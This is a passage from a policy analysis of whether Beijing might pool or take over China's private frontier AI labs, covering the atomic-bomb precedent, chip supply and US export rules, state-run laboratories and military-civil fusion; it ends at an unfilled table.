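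Sources don't agree on what the whole programme cost. The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb* names *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), by John Wilson Lewis and Xue Litai, as the main English-language source. Lewis and Xue estimated that the atomic bomb alone cost 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices, or about $4.1 billion, roughly two years of China's defence budget at the time. Foreign Minister Chen Yi thought China needed the bomb even if it had to go without trousers. But even some patriotic Chinese thought the bomb cost too much for such a poor country. The Hong Kong newspaper publisher and novelist Louis Cha argued in 1964 that the economy should come first.

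### What is new in the "new-type" system

Officials call this way of concentrating the country's resources the "whole-nation system" (举国体制). They have also used the term for state training of Olympic athletes. In October 2019, a few months after Washington restricted sales to Huawei, the Party's Central Committee called for a "new-type" version to develop key technologies in a "socialist market economy".

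Three later decisions made the idea more concrete. In September 2022 a Party commission under Xi Jinping approved an opinion on the system. The official summary calls for stronger Party and state leadership of major research, but also for full use of market mechanisms and a larger role for companies in innovation. In March 2023 the Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission, whose tasks include coordinating the state laboratories. In October 2025 the Party's proposals for the current five-year plan called for improving the system and tied it to "extraordinary measures" for chips and other technologies. Those measures later appeared in the plan.

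Under the old system, a ministry told its own factory what to make, and the state was the only buyer. Under the new one, the state picks a problem and pays some of the cost, while a company can lead the work, as the five-year plan encourages, and sell the results. Officials also hold open competitions in which teams bid to work on a published problem.

The Jamestown Foundation describes a similar division of labour in AI. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies turn breakthroughs into products. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that companies should lead the system that joins industry, universities and research.

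These texts don't guarantee that the labs will stay private. The Chinese word for "enterprise" (企业) covers state-owned companies as well as private ones, so Beijing could follow the policy exactly and still choose China Mobile to lead a national AGI project.

### Zhu Songchun's proposal

Zhu Songchun, director of the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), proposed in March 2023 that China treat AGI as the "Two Bombs, One Satellite" of the present era, according to a Chinese press account translated in ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*. He was then a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the leadership but can't make laws. He compared AGI's influence to that of an atomic bomb in information technology and warned that the American lead could grow.

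Zhu's original text does not appear to be public. However, *Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Georgetown University's CSET research centre, independently reports that Zhu compared his institute's project to the bomb programme in declarations to state bodies.

Zhu's comparison sounds more drastic than the measures he proposed. He wanted national planning for AGI, with clusters of research, industry and investment funds under domestic control. In the translated account, he does not call for nationalizing companies. He also had an interest in the outcome, since a national programme would probably bring his institute more money.

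Other delegates that week wanted companies to play a larger part. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security firm 360, suggested pairing big technology companies with research institutes, as Microsoft had paired with OpenAI. Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek asked for a public computing platform that start-ups could use.

No official reply to Zhu appears to be public either. The day after the press reported his proposal, the science minister, Wang Zhigang, answered journalists' questions about ChatGPT and about strengthening companies' role in innovation (Science and Technology Daily's *直面基础研究难点、用梅西解释ChatGPT……科技部部长王志刚回应热点*, 2023), but he was not responding to Zhu. Two months later Bai Chunli, a former president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, urged China to use the new-type system for AI (Huanqiu's *2030年我国人工智能核心产业规模将超过1万亿元*, 2023), but like Zhu, he was speaking as an adviser.

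Officials continued to give Zhu a platform. CGTN (2024) reported that at an official press event in March 2024, he called AGI a typical example of Xi's "new quality productive forces". That month a vice-minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, told a forum that the government had always treated integrating AI with the economy as an important goal, according to the China Development Research Foundation. The 2026 five-year plan went no further than "exploring" paths to AGI. Beijing has evidently tolerated the comparison with the bomb without adopting it as policy.

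### How far AGI resembles the bomb

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argued in 2025 that comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons overlook differences in how the two technologies work and affect the world. They were writing about international regulation, but the differences also matter for a state takeover of AI labs.

The bomb's designers knew a bomb was possible because the United States had exploded one in 1945. Jiao and Sun write that scientists already understood the basic principles. There is no agreed design for AGI, and Zhu himself disagrees with the leading labs about how to build it. He rejects large language models, and in January 2025 he argued that China should try several routes at once, according to CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. A single state project would have to choose between these routes or divide its resources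 among them.

The hydrogen bomb is a partial counterexample. Its most important design principle was secret, so physicists employed by the Chinese state had to work it out themselves, and they did. But they knew that other countries had already built one. If an American lab built something that was clearly AGI, Chinese researchers would also know it was possible, and the case for concentrating on one goal would be stronger than it is now.

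The bomb programme also served only the state and had no product to sell. China's AI labs serve hundreds of millions of people and many businesses. The government's 2026 work report, quoted in China Daily's *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (2026), encourages "large-scale commercial application of AI in key sectors and fields". A lab under military-style command would have difficulty doing this commercial work.

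The special commission never had to take over a successful private laboratory, because China had already converted almost all its private industry to joint state-private ownership by the end of 1956. The former owners lost control of their businesses and received fixed interest, usually 5% a year. That conversion is a closer precedent for absorbing private companies than the bomb program is. But it was part of a plan to end capitalism, whereas today's leaders rely on private firms for growth and jobs.

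AI scientists also have more choice of employer than the bomb scientists, who had little, as the departures from DeepSeek showed. Beijing could restrict such moves, but it can't easily force people to have good ideas. Many of the bomb scientists also believed that their country might face nuclear attack. A lab's staff might feel the same after a serious international crisis, but probably wouldn't if Beijing were only trying to catch up on a benchmark.

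Secrecy would require the largest change in how the labs work. The bomb scientists could not publish or discuss their work, while most Chinese labs release their models' weights. Some official advisers want this openness to continue. Wang Jian, a computer scientist who advises the leadership through the same body as Zhu, said in March 2026 that China could contribute more to the world through open source and that people should worry less about rivalry with the United States (China Daily's *Chinese AI expert urges focus on global impact over AI rivalry* (2026)).

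### The chip industry as a modern test

Semiconductors are a better test of the new-type system than nuclear weapons, because China's chip companies operate in a market. The state mainly pooled money. The Big Fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. It bought stakes in many companies, and local governments added land, loans and money of their own.

Ownership remained mixed. The state controls Naura, which makes chip-making equipment. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has state-linked bodies among its main shareholders but no controlling owner. Huawei, which designs AI chips, says its employees own it. Beijing did not merge these companies, even though American sanctions gave it a strong reason to make them work together.

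Huawei, a private company, has a central role in the Chinese project that most resembles the bomb program. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. These machines print the finest patterns on chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. According to Reuters's unnamed sources, Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state institutes under the oversight of the Central Science and Technology Commission, and some recruits worked under false names. The prototype could produce the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. If the report is right, Beijing can get much of the secrecy and coordination it had in the 1960s without owning the company that coordinates the work.

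The broader results are uneven. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC had made despite American export controls. But outside estimates suggest that China fell well short of its aim to meet 70% of its own chip demand by 2025.

Some of the money went to waste. Hongxin, a company in Wuhan, planned a chip factory worth 128 billion yuan but never began commercial production. Tsinghua Unigroup, a partly state-owned chip group that had borrowed heavily, defaulted in 2020. In 2022, anti-corruption investigators detained the head of the Big Fund. Zhu sees a similar danger in AI, and in 2025 he warned of "chaotic investment" in the field (Cai, 2025, *‘Giving machines a heart’*).

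A district government took over Hongxin's shares in late 2020, after the money had run out. One failed factory is weak evidence, but it suggests that a lab in financial trouble might be easier for the state to absorb than a successful one.

The chip drive is a better guide to how Beijing might organise computing power than to how it would manage researchers. A chip factory needs machines, chemicals and software from hundreds of suppliers, so somebody has to coordinate them. A model developer depends on fewer partners, and several labs can try competing ideas at the same time.

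### Which level the precedent supports

An exact copy of the bomb programme would put the labs at level 5, under direct state command. But Beijing has spent years designing a version for an economy with private companies, and that version points to level 4. The state would assign the companies parts of a national project, pool some computing power and perhaps impose secrecy on selected teams, while the companies kept their owners and other business.

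A small version of this arrangement already exists in Wuhan. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes a joint AGI platform that an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a local development zone announced in 2021. The institute and Huawei then built a large model with another local institute, and it runs at a public computing centre. Huawei took part without being taken over by the state. The model is not among China's leading ones, so the Wuhan case does not show that such cooperation produces frontier AI.

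The bomb programme would become a better guide if leaders decided that AGI was mainly a weapon, knew roughly how to build it and were willing to give up most of its commercial use. Even then, they could start with one lab or a few hundred people. The clearest sign that they had gone further would be a state commission ordering researchers to move from one organisation to another. Zhou Enlai's commission had that power, but today's science commission has not publicly used it on the AI labs. Creating a new commission with a large budget would not be enough evidence.

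## Scarce chips as a reason to pool the labs

A shortage of chips could bring the labs together even if Beijing never treats AGI as a new atomic bomb. If the largest training run produces the best model, rival labs that each train a medium-sized model are wasting chips that could have trained a single large model.

### What five labs could train together

The largest Chinese training runs have each used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI figures cited in ChinaTalk (2026). Five runs of that size would total 10²⁶ FLOP, which is also one of the thresholds in Beijing's proposed export rules. As of 20 October 2026, no Chinese lab had released a model estimated to have used that much training compute.

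Even this pooled run would be only a fifth the size of Epoch AI's tentative estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model. There appears to be no public estimate for the closed American models of 2026, but the largest probably used more compute than Grok 4.

The table converts these figures into Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. The conversion assumes each chip runs for 90 days at 40% of its rated speed, which is about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

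| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| One of the largest Chinese runs | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6,400 |
| Five such runs in one | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 |

A cluster of 32,000 chips is not enormous for a country that added more than a million AI chips in 2024, though many of those were weaker than an H100 and went to scattered sites. Beijing may therefore need to gather chips more than it needs to merge companies.

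Pooling could bring a large gain. The Institute for Progress estimates that the American labs' 16-fold advantage in compute is worth a lead of about 13 months. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, each is worth a little over three months. Five equal labs that pooled all their compute would gain about seven and a half months, slightly more than the whole gap between the public models. This is a best case because it assumes that every chip moves to the joint project without loss, and even then the labs could make the gain only once.

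It also assumes that compute matters as much as the institute believes. Chinese labs have stayed within six or seven months of the American frontier with far smaller training runs. One reason is a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of a large model processes each piece of text. Z.ai claims that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), match models with two to three trillion.

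Distillation also helps Chinese labs do more with scarce compute, because they can train many times on an answer that took an American model a lot of compute to produce. In a 2024 experiment described in The Business Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model.

American labs are making distillation harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Voice of America that this mainly affects post-training, which refines a finished model for particular tasks. Pretraining, which builds the model's basic abilities, still takes a lot of computing power. If Chinese labs can borrow less from American models, the size of their own training runs will matter more, which will strengthen the case for pooling.

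### The American limit on rented chips

Washington has also made large training runs harder. For several years Chinese companies could not legally import the best American chips but could apparently rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of these chips, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (The National Law Review, 2026).

A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, has restricted this trade since 19 November 2026. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has the stated aim of denying companies from "countries of concern" the use of American chips to train advanced models.

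The rule requires a licence to knowingly ship advanced chips to data centres outside the United States that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A Chinese lab can't avoid the rule by using a foreign subsidiary, because it also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these places. Using an intermediary doesn't help either, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Chips already installed abroad can also require permission if the operator starts using them for a large Chinese customer.

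The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power, and linked data centres count as one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) equates this to about 750 Nvidia H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. On the assumptions in the table, 750 H100s would take more than two years to complete one of China's largest training runs. Without a licence, a lab can still rent enough chips for experiments, but not for a flagship model.

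Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products, are exempt. ByteDance could presumably keep renting chips for its video feeds but not for training its Doubao models.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and VOA reports that officials will consider each request separately. The labs may therefore keep some of this capacity. But it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the grace period, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The Commerce Department also maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster thinks the department's claims about past arrangements can be contested, but a nervous operator might drop its Chinese customers rather than challenge them.

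China still has one legal source of Nvidia chips. A January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) lets officials approve, case by case, exports of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200.

### Early effects on Z.ai and Moonshot

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the release was late partly because of American safeguards against distillation, The Business Times reported. One source said the new rule, which had not yet contributed to the delay, could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

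Moonshot is more exposed because it prefers to train abroad. Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for its Kimi K3 model, according to a report from The Information that Cornelißen cites. If Moonshot loses all its overseas capacity, the longer gap it expects between releases could delay Kimi K4 until mid-2027. The company has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe, which may not help much because the rule applies there too.

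Other labs are better prepared. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors, while Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas Nvidia chips.

This difference could give Beijing leverage over Moonshot, which has a strong team but may soon have too few chips, and so would find it hard to refuse a place on a state cluster, even with conditions attached. But the rule also leaves Beijing fewer chips to pool, because those in Indonesia or Europe would be of little use to a Chinese state project. The figure of 10²⁶ assumes that the labs could repeat in China the runs that some of them did on chips rented abroad.

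### Why chips don't simply add up

A joint project would have to start a new training run, with thousands of chips working on the same model, because nobody can combine five finished models into one that is five times as large. Each chip processes part of the data, and the chips repeatedly exchange their results, so one slow group can hold up all the others.

Nvidia and Huawei chips are hard to mix in such a run because they use different software. Most AI code relies on Nvidia's CUDA, while Huawei's chips use CANN. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its code from CUDA to CANN. Engineers have to rewrite the routines that do the arithmetic and then check that the results agree, since a small error can spoil a run weeks later.

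In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei chips, but that repeated technical problems had forced it back to Nvidia chips for training. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei systems can sustain long training runs.

Huawei's chips are also much slower than Nvidia's newest. Tom's Hardware lists the upcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 petaFLOPS, or 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, in very low-precision arithmetic. Nvidia's Rubin reaches 35 to 50 petaFLOPS, depending on the task, and reads its memory about five times as fast. China would need many more chips to do the same work, along with the power to run them and the cabling to connect them.

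Distance adds further delay. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of updates is about two terabytes. Sending that over a 100-gigabit-per-second link between two cities takes 160 seconds, whereas a training step often takes less than a minute. Engineers can compress the updates or exchange them less often, and Google has trained large models across several data centres. But Google used its own chips and network, while a Chinese project would have to connect sites that different companies and local governments had built for other purposes.

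Training code also differs from lab to lab in how it prepares data, divides a model among chips and recovers when a machine fails. If a joint project adopted DeepSeek's code, everyone from the other four labs would have to learn it. A six-month changeover would use up most of the seven and a half months that pooling might gain.

### What rivalry gives that one run does not

Separate labs can try different approaches. If five labs each try a new design with a one-in-five chance of a major improvement, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%, compared with 20% for a single run with one design, however many chips it uses.

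The real advantage is smaller because the labs copy one another and their attempts are not independent. A joint project could also test several designs on small models before choosing one for the large run. But some problems appear only at full scale, and a failed run would waste most of the country's best computing power for months.

The labs duplicate some of each other's work, for example by collecting the same web pages and training similar models on them. Open releases reduce this waste, because a lab that publishes its weights and methods saves its rivals from repeating the work. A joint project could share results without waiting for a release.

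Pooling would also take chips away from customers. The chips that train models can also run them for users, so a government that wants AI in wide use could not easily reserve its best clusters for one experiment for long.

Pooling therefore makes the most sense if researchers already know what to build and mainly lack the chips to build it. If they are still looking for the right method, five smaller attempts are probably worth more than one large one.

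### Concentrating chips without merging the labs

Beijing could get much of the benefit of pooling the labs by deciding who gets the chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Whether Huawei met that target is unclear, but even half as many would be enough for several large clusters.

The state may already ration chip manufacturing capacity. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had begun to influence how SMIC, the contract chipmaker, divided its output and were giving Huawei priority. Officials could quietly do the same with Huawei's own customers, since Huawei would only have to deliver to some labs before others.

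Reuters reported in July 2025 that many Chinese data centres were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity and that officials wanted to link them into a national network and sell the surplus. For the reasons above, such a network would be poorly suited to one giant training run, but it could take over chatbots and small experiments, which would free the labs' best clusters for training.

The table compares these options with tighter forms of pooling.

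| Arrangement | What the state decides | Level of control |
|---|---|---|
| National network that rents out spare capacity | Technical standards and perhaps prices | 1 |
| Quotas for Huawei chips | How many chips each lab can buy | 2 |
| First claim on chips for one favoured lab | Which lab can attempt the largest run | 2, or 3 if the state gets priority access to the model |
| Shared cluster for a state project | Which lab does which part of the work, and when | 4 |
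| Joint run under a state director | What the staff do, how they use the computers and what they release | 5, if an order gives the state all three powers |

Chip quotas are at level 2 because the labs would still choose what to train. The shared cluster is at level 4 and would fit China's "new-type whole-nation system". *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by American forecasters, describes a single guarded computing zone, which goes further than the shared cluster.

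Favouring one lab looks like the least disruptive way to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. If DeepSeek received enough Huawei chips for one large cluster, it could train the model with its own code and staff, without merging with another company. The other labs would resent the decision and have even more reason to resist a merger, and Alibaba could fall back on chips of its own design.

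## State-run laboratories as vehicles for a national project

Beijing could give one lab more chips without creating a new institution, but to take a lab over, it would need an organisation to receive the staff, the computers or the shares. A state research institute could take in seconded researchers and run a common cluster, but it is poorly suited to running a business with millions of customers. A state enterprise such as China Mobile could buy a lab and keep selling its products.

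### The candidates

Seven state bodies that train their own models are the most obvious vehicles for a national project. Computing capacity is in petaFLOPS, and one Nvidia H100 is rated at about one petaFLOPS. A dash means no reliable recent figure is public.

| Organisation | Founder or owner | Computing | Notable model | Ties to private firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai city government, 2020 | Over 30,000 chips, unconfirmed | Intern-S2-Preview (2026) | SenseTime helped to found it |
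| Pengcheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | Guangdong and Shenzhen governments, 2018 | About 1,000 petaFLOPS in its main machine of 2020 | PengCheng Mind (2023) | Joint models with Huawei and Baidu |
| Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Science ministry and Beijing city, 2018 | – | Emu3.5 (2025), for images and text | Former researchers at Z.ai and Moonshot |
| Beijing Institute for General AI (BIGAI) | Science ministry and Beijing city, 2020 | – | Tong Tong (2024), a simulated child | Works mainly with universities |
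| Institute of Automation (CASIA) | Chinese Academy of Sciences, 1956 | 400 petaFLOPS at a shared centre in Wuhan | Zidong Taichu | Huawei |
| China Telecom's AI unit | Central state enterprise | Own data centres | TeleChat series | Parent is a DeepSeek investor |
| China Mobile's AI unit | Central state enterprise | Own data centres, one with a claimed 1,500 petaFLOPS | Jiutian series | Parent has invested in DeepSeek and Moonshot |

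Most of these machines are small for frontier training. One of the largest Chinese training runs would occupy about 6,400 H100s for 90 days, while the Wuhan centre has the nominal computing power of about 400 H100s.

The Shanghai laboratory may be an exception. LabIndex's *PJLab*, an anonymous online profile, credits it with more than 30,000 AI chips and an annual budget of 5 to 8 billion yuan. The chip count is close to the 32,000 H100s that a pooled run of five labs would need, but nobody has confirmed it, and many of the chips may be much weaker than an H100.

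The telecoms companies have far more money than the institutes. China Mobile alone made a profit of about 138 billion yuan in 2024. At DeepSeek's November 2026 valuation, buying half of the company would still cost China Mobile more than two years of profit.

Public staff numbers are incomplete. The Shanghai laboratory credits about 125 people with its latest model, and CASIA planned a team of 200 for an institute it leads in Wuhan. Either team would be large enough to train a serious model.

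### How good their models are

The Shanghai laboratory has the strongest record in general language models. On 4 February 2026 it released the weights of Intern-S1-Pro, a scientific model with a trillion parameters, about 22 billion of which are used for any one piece of text (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026)). In August it followed with a smaller, more capable model, which Bai, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Intern-S2-Preview*. The table gives some of their results; higher scores are better.

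| Test | Intern-S2-Preview | Alibaba Qwen3.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Moonshot Kimi K2.7-Code | Z.ai GLM-5.2 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 89.8 | 87.8 | 86.9 | 87.1 | 87.2 | 90.1 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 61.6 | 43.6 | 55.4 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.2 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 67.4 | 51.3 | 64.0 | 66.3 | 77.9 | 84.6 |
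| Reproducing research (ResearchClawBench) | 18.4 | 15.9 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 23.4 | 21.7 |
| Crystal structures (MP20) | 67.9 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 1.5 | 15.6 |

By these figures, the state model beats DeepSeek's on all five tests and loses to Z.ai's on three. But the laboratory ran most of the comparison itself, and Moonshot had moved on to Kimi K3 by August. The state model's huge lead on crystal structures comes from a test set that the laboratory prepared in-house, for a kind of task the model had trained on.

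The general scores are still respectable enough to cast doubt on the idea that state labs can't build good models. But the Shanghai laboratory had help from a private company, Alibaba. A smaller version of Intern-S2-Preview, with 35 billion parameters, is "continued pretrained from Qwen3.5", according to the laboratory's own description, InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*. This means its researchers took Alibaba's finished model and trained it further. The large version probably began the same way, since it has the same number of parameters as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and shares parts of its design.

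Intern-S1-Pro also builds on a private company's model. The laboratory made it by expanding Intern-S1, whose language component was Alibaba's Qwen3. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports that the further pretraining used 6 trillion tokens, or pieces of text and images. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, implies about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the compute in one of the largest Chinese runs.

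The laboratory is good at refining a strong model, but its recent flagship models don't show that it could train a frontier model from scratch. A national project that wanted its own secret base model would need that skill, and most of that expertise is at the private labs. If the project only needed a good starting point, it could download one for free, as the laboratory did.

The other institutes are harder to compare because they have pursued different goals. BAAI measured Emu3.5 against a Google image model. BIGAI's Tong Tong learns household tasks in a simulated home and doesn't compete with chatbots. China Telecom's researchers claimed in 2025 that their T1 model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini, but those models dated from 2024.

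Few outsiders seem to use the state models. InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview-397B* page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, showed 404 downloads in a month. That count excludes people who use the model through the laboratory's paid interface, but it suggests that the laboratory has little of the developer following that DeepSeek and Alibaba have.

### The Wuhan project and another route to AGI

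A national project might not need the private labs' language models if a different method led to AGI. Hannas and colleagues, the CSET researchers who studied Wuhan in May 2025, think the state's top AI institutes are preparing for that possibility.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA) and Huawei launched a platform for local industry in 2021. By September 2024, the computing centre behind it had reportedly served 300 companies. The centre also hosts Zidong Taichu, a model that processes text, images and other kinds of data.

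The other group set up an institute led by Peking University in November 2022. Its chief scientist is Zhu Songchun, who also runs BIGAI and proposed treating AGI like the bomb programme. The institute is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society whose residents are AI agents. A BIGAI laboratory head said in March 2025 that the simulator contained millions of simulated people. Officials could use it to test policies before trying them on the city, and Zhu listed monitoring population flows among its uses.

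Supporters of this approach see a weakness in language models, which learn mostly from fixed collections of text. An embodied system learns by acting in a real or simulated environment and observing the results. Its developers give it values that both motivate it to explore and keep its behaviour within limits the Party accepts. As the system helps run factories and public services, it collects data about how the city works. This data should improve the system, which would lead to wider use and more data. Hannas and colleagues think this cycle could eventually produce AGI, and they expect Beijing to extend the project to other cities if it shows promise.

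There is some evidence of state support for research on realistic simulations with many agents. In January 2025 China's main science funding agency invited such research in a guide to AGI projects. A Tsinghua University group released a social simulator of this kind the next month.

However, the study has no measurements showing that data from the 300 companies the system serves made it more generally intelligent. Much of its evidence comes from the developers and the local press, who both have reasons to make the project sound important. A simulated society can also teach an AI only what its designers put into it, including their mistakes about how people behave.

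The approach also relies on language models, which run the agents in Tsinghua's simulator. If better simulated people require better language models, the Wuhan groups will depend on labs like DeepSeek and Alibaba for progress. Since the study came out, the most visible advances towards general abilities, in coding, mathematics and research, have come from language models. If Beijing came to believe in the embodied route anyway, it would have less reason to absorb the companies that build language models.

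### Absorbing private staff

A state lab could serve a national project by taking in researchers from the private labs, either under an order or by offering them better jobs. The Shanghai laboratory already recruits widely. In spring 2025 it offered jobs to new graduates and internships that could become permanent (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai AI lab launches 2025 spring campus recruitment*, 2025). That summer it also looked abroad for "leading scientists" who could define research problems for others (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai AI Lab launches summer recruitment for global research talent*, 2025).

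The laboratory is a "new-type research institution" (新型研发机构), a legal category that gives it more freedom over pay and hiring than an ordinary public institute has, though it has no shares to offer employees.

All of this is ordinary recruitment of individuals. None of the seven bodies is publicly known to have absorbed the core team of a leading private lab. Ordering such a team to move would also risk resignations, which would reduce the value of a takeover. Of the three roles, taking in a lab's core team is the only one that could amount to formal absorption, and it has the least precedent.

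### Hosting joint training runs

State labs have more experience lending computers and staff to a company to build a shared model. In 2021, Pengcheng Laboratory and Huawei trained PanGu-α, an early Chinese language model with up to 200 billion parameters, on 2,048 Huawei chips. Later that year, Pengcheng worked with Baidu on ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which had 260 billion parameters. Both companies kept their staff and went on to develop rival products.

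The Shanghai laboratory has since developed the technical means to do something similar. Its engineers made Intern-S1-Pro four times as large as its predecessor while losing only about 20% of training efficiency. For Intern-S2-Preview, they made reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, 1.7 times as fast. In March 2026, the laboratory and its partners launched a platform that centrally schedules computing power for research, according to GMT8 Press' *Shanghai launches super-intelligent integration computing power platform and scientific intelligence database* (2026).

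But scheduling many separate jobs is much easier than getting competitors to work on a single one. Pengcheng had only one corporate partner on each project, so no company had to share secrets with a direct rival. In a joint training run, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba would each have to reveal methods that give them an advantage. A state lab might be a more acceptable host than any of the three companies because it sells little, but it could not be fully neutral if it had its own model to promote.

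Hosting would put the labs at level 4 if the state assigned them the work. It fits what these institutes have already done, and The Cairo Review lists partnerships with national labs among the steps Beijing would probably try before expropriation.

### Testing other labs' models

The institutes already test private models routinely. The Shanghai laboratory maintains OpenCompass, a set of tools for comparing language models, and used it to score its competitors in the table above. BAAI runs a similar service called FlagEval. A regulator could use the institutes' existing staff and software to find out what a new model can do.

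Certification requires the power to keep a failed model off the market, and that power belongs to the CAC, the internet regulator. A laboratory that publishes a poor score has no authority of its own to stop the release. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the detailed security requirements for generative AI also came from TC260, a standards committee associated with the CAC.

Beijing could connect the two by requiring a state lab's approval before the CAC registers a model. This would be level 3 control and would need no change of owner or new cluster. The main difficulty is that the Shanghai laboratory would have a conflict of interest, because it develops models that compete with those it would judge. A private lab might therefore hesitate to show it an unreleased system. Beijing could avoid this by giving the job to a body that doesn't train models.

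### Which way researchers move

BAAI is the clearest case of a state lab training people for private firms. In 2021 it presented Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters and was then among the largest models in the world. Tang Jie, who led the work, also co-founded Zhipu, now Z.ai. Yang Zhilin contributed to Wu Dao before he founded Moonshot. The paper that introduced the first GLM model lists both men as co-authors and BAAI as one of the institutions behind it. Two of China's seven leading labs therefore grew partly out of state-supported research.

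Others have joined the state-run laboratories, mostly in senior posts. Zhou Bowen ran AI research at the online retailer JD.com and founded a start-up before he became director of the Shanghai laboratory in 2024. Wang Zhongyuan, who took over BAAI the same year, came from the video company Kuaishou. Zhu and the Wuhan institute's executive director, Wu Zhiqiang, both returned from American universities.

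Others work for companies and state laboratories at the same time. The Shanghai laboratory credits Intern-S2-Preview to people including Lin Dahua, a co-founder of SenseTime. Chinese policy documents promote mobility between companies and research institutes, along with better pay for researchers, according to the Cairo Review.

These are a handful of prominent careers, and there appears to be no public count of moves in either direction. They suggest that state labs can attract experienced managers but often lose ambitious researchers to companies they can help found. Beijing has benefited from that loss, since Z.ai and Moonshot have built better general models than BAAI. To reverse the loss, the state would have to offer researchers something the companies can't, most likely computing power.

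## Military access to private labs

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has its own reasons to want the best AI models, which come from the private labs. It already uses these labs' models, often without dealing with the labs at all. If it could get frontier AI only from labs under its command, military need might lead to a takeover even while the civilian ministries were content to steer the labs.

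### How military-civil fusion works

Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is the policy of making civilian technology, companies and talent available to the armed forces, and vice versa. Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007 and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence policy, though officials now use the phrase less in public. One aim is to bring competition into a defence industry that state conglomerates have long dominated.

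Most publicly visible PLA purchasing starts when a unit publishes a procurement notice. Companies bid, and the unit later announces the winner and usually the price. A good record can lead to invitation-only contracts that outsiders never see. Companies that want classified work must first pass a security review, and the rules limit foreign ownership. Those limits would make classified contracts awkward for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, whose parent companies are registered in the Cayman Islands, but probably not for DeepSeek.

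Joint laboratories allow longer-term cooperation. In 2018 Baidu and an institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state defence conglomerate, set one up for command-and-control technology. In peacetime the armed forces also draw on civilian staff, mainly contractors' engineers, along with members of militia units that some technology companies host. In a mobilization, the state could call up specialists.

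Open-weight models require none of these arrangements. A PLA institute can download one and run it on a network with no internet connection, and the developer may never find out.

### Who wins the contracts

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), published by the Georgetown research centre CSET, is the largest public study of the PLA's AI contracts. It covers 2,857 award notices for AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The notices list 1,560 winners, and the study examines in more detail the 338 that won at least two contracts. The table divides these repeat winners by type. The contract values exclude notices that gave no price.

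| Type of supplier | Repeat winners | Total value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
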